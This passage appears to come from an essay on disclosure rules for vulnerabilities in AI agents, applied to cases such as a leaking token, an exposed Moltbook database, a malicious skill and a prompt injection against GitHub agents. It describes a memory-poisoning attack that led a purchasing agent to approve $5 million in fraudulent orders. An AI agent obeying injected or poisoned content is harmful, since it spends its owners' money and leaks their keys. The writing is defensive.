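Automatic updates are also an attractive target, because someone who takes over the release process could put malware on every copy overnight. Two maintainers should therefore approve each release, and owners should be able to return to the previous version. Releasing in stages also helps. If a new version goes to 5% of an agent's 100,000 self-updating copies six hours before the rest, maintainers who notice a malicious release in that time can limit it to 5,000 machines.

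If the release is genuine, the same delay leaves the other 95,000 machines vulnerable for six more hours. The first attempt on marimo came after nine hours, so maintainers could shorten the first stage for a flaw under attack. They shouldn't skip the second approval, because an attacker would use a false emergency to hurry them.

### Attackers don't follow rules

No disclosure rule can stop an attacker who finds a flaw first, as happened with MONAI Label. But under the rules above, other owners would have heard within days, instead of two months later, that they should take their servers off the internet.

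Some finders will ignore the rules too, especially if they want publicity. Maintainers can refuse to credit them in the advisory, but that is a weak punishment for a company that has already been in the news. The rules still help if most finders cooperate, because that makes the first person to learn of a flaw more likely to report it properly.

### The rules applied to four cases

#### CVE-2026-25253

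The people involved already did much of what the rules require. Ethiack confirmed the leaking token, reported it and supplied a proposed fix, and the maintainers released a stable version within four days. The rules would have changed the last part:

1. On 27 January, the maintainers would have started work on Ethiack's patch in a private copy of the code.
2. On 28 January, they would have released the new version and the advisory as soon as the code became public. In reality, the stable release came about 32 hours later.
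3. On 29 January, finders would have told owners to install the release, without demonstrating the attack or publishing an exploit.
4. By 11 February, they could have published everything.

If the maintainers needed the 32 hours for testing, they would have kept the code private until 30 January. Owners would have received the fix no earlier, but attackers couldn't have studied it first. If a second finder had reported the flaw during the wait, the maintainers would have had a reason to tell owners to stop the agent until the release.

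This flaw has no confirmed victims, so nobody can say the rules would have prevented an attack. They would have eliminated the 13 hours when a demonstration seems to have been public without a stable release. An automatic updater would probably have helped more, since most owners who update manually are still vulnerable a week later.

#### Moltbook

Schlicht closed the database within three hours of hearing from Wiz, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference. Taking the whole site offline as soon as he received the report could have protected the tables he closed last, and a site where agents chat with each other can close for an evening without much harm.

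O'Reilly's attempts to get an answer are a better test of the rules. Under them, he would have gone to a coordinator and to Supabase after a few hours. Supabase might have agreed to suspend access to the database, or at least had a working address for its customer. His public post would have told owners to disconnect their agents and replace their keys, without mentioning the database. Leaving it out might not have kept the exposure secret for long, because Wiz's researchers had found the site's key within minutes of ordinary browsing.

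The rules couldn't have undone any copying that had already happened, so owners would still have needed to replace keys they had put in private messages. A default setting that blocks access until a developer writes access rules would have prevented the exposure, even with a founder who left the programming to an AI.

#### A malicious skill

Under the rules, a malicious skill counts as an attack already under way, so the finder reports the skill's name to the registry and publishes it the same day. Koi did roughly this in February, so the rules would not have changed its announcement much.

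Disclosure rules could have helped more after the announcement if agents had checked their skills against Koi's list every day and key issuers had cancelled any stolen keys that investigators recovered. The earliest victims would have lost their data under any disclosure rule.

#### A prompt injection with no complete fix

If a 30-day limit had applied to Guan's attack on agents that work inside GitHub, owners would have been warned about the dangerous settings by November 2025 instead of April 2026.

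The companies would have spent those 30 days removing unnecessary tools and permissions instead of looking for a perfect defence. The 14-day limit on holding back exploits is too short here, because the same text may keep working on agents whose owners haven't changed anything. The finder should keep the exact text private for longer. Attackers could still write their own version, so the warning would protect only the owners who acted on it.

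People who never see the warning depend on limits that the agent can't change. The Next Web describes an attack on an AI purchasing agent with a $10,000 limit. The attackers altered its memory to make it treat the limit as $500,000, and it approved $5 million in fraudulent orders. A check in ordinary code, outside the agent's memory, would have stopped every order above $10,000. The attackers could still have split the $5 million into 500 orders of $10,000, so the code would also need a limit on the total.
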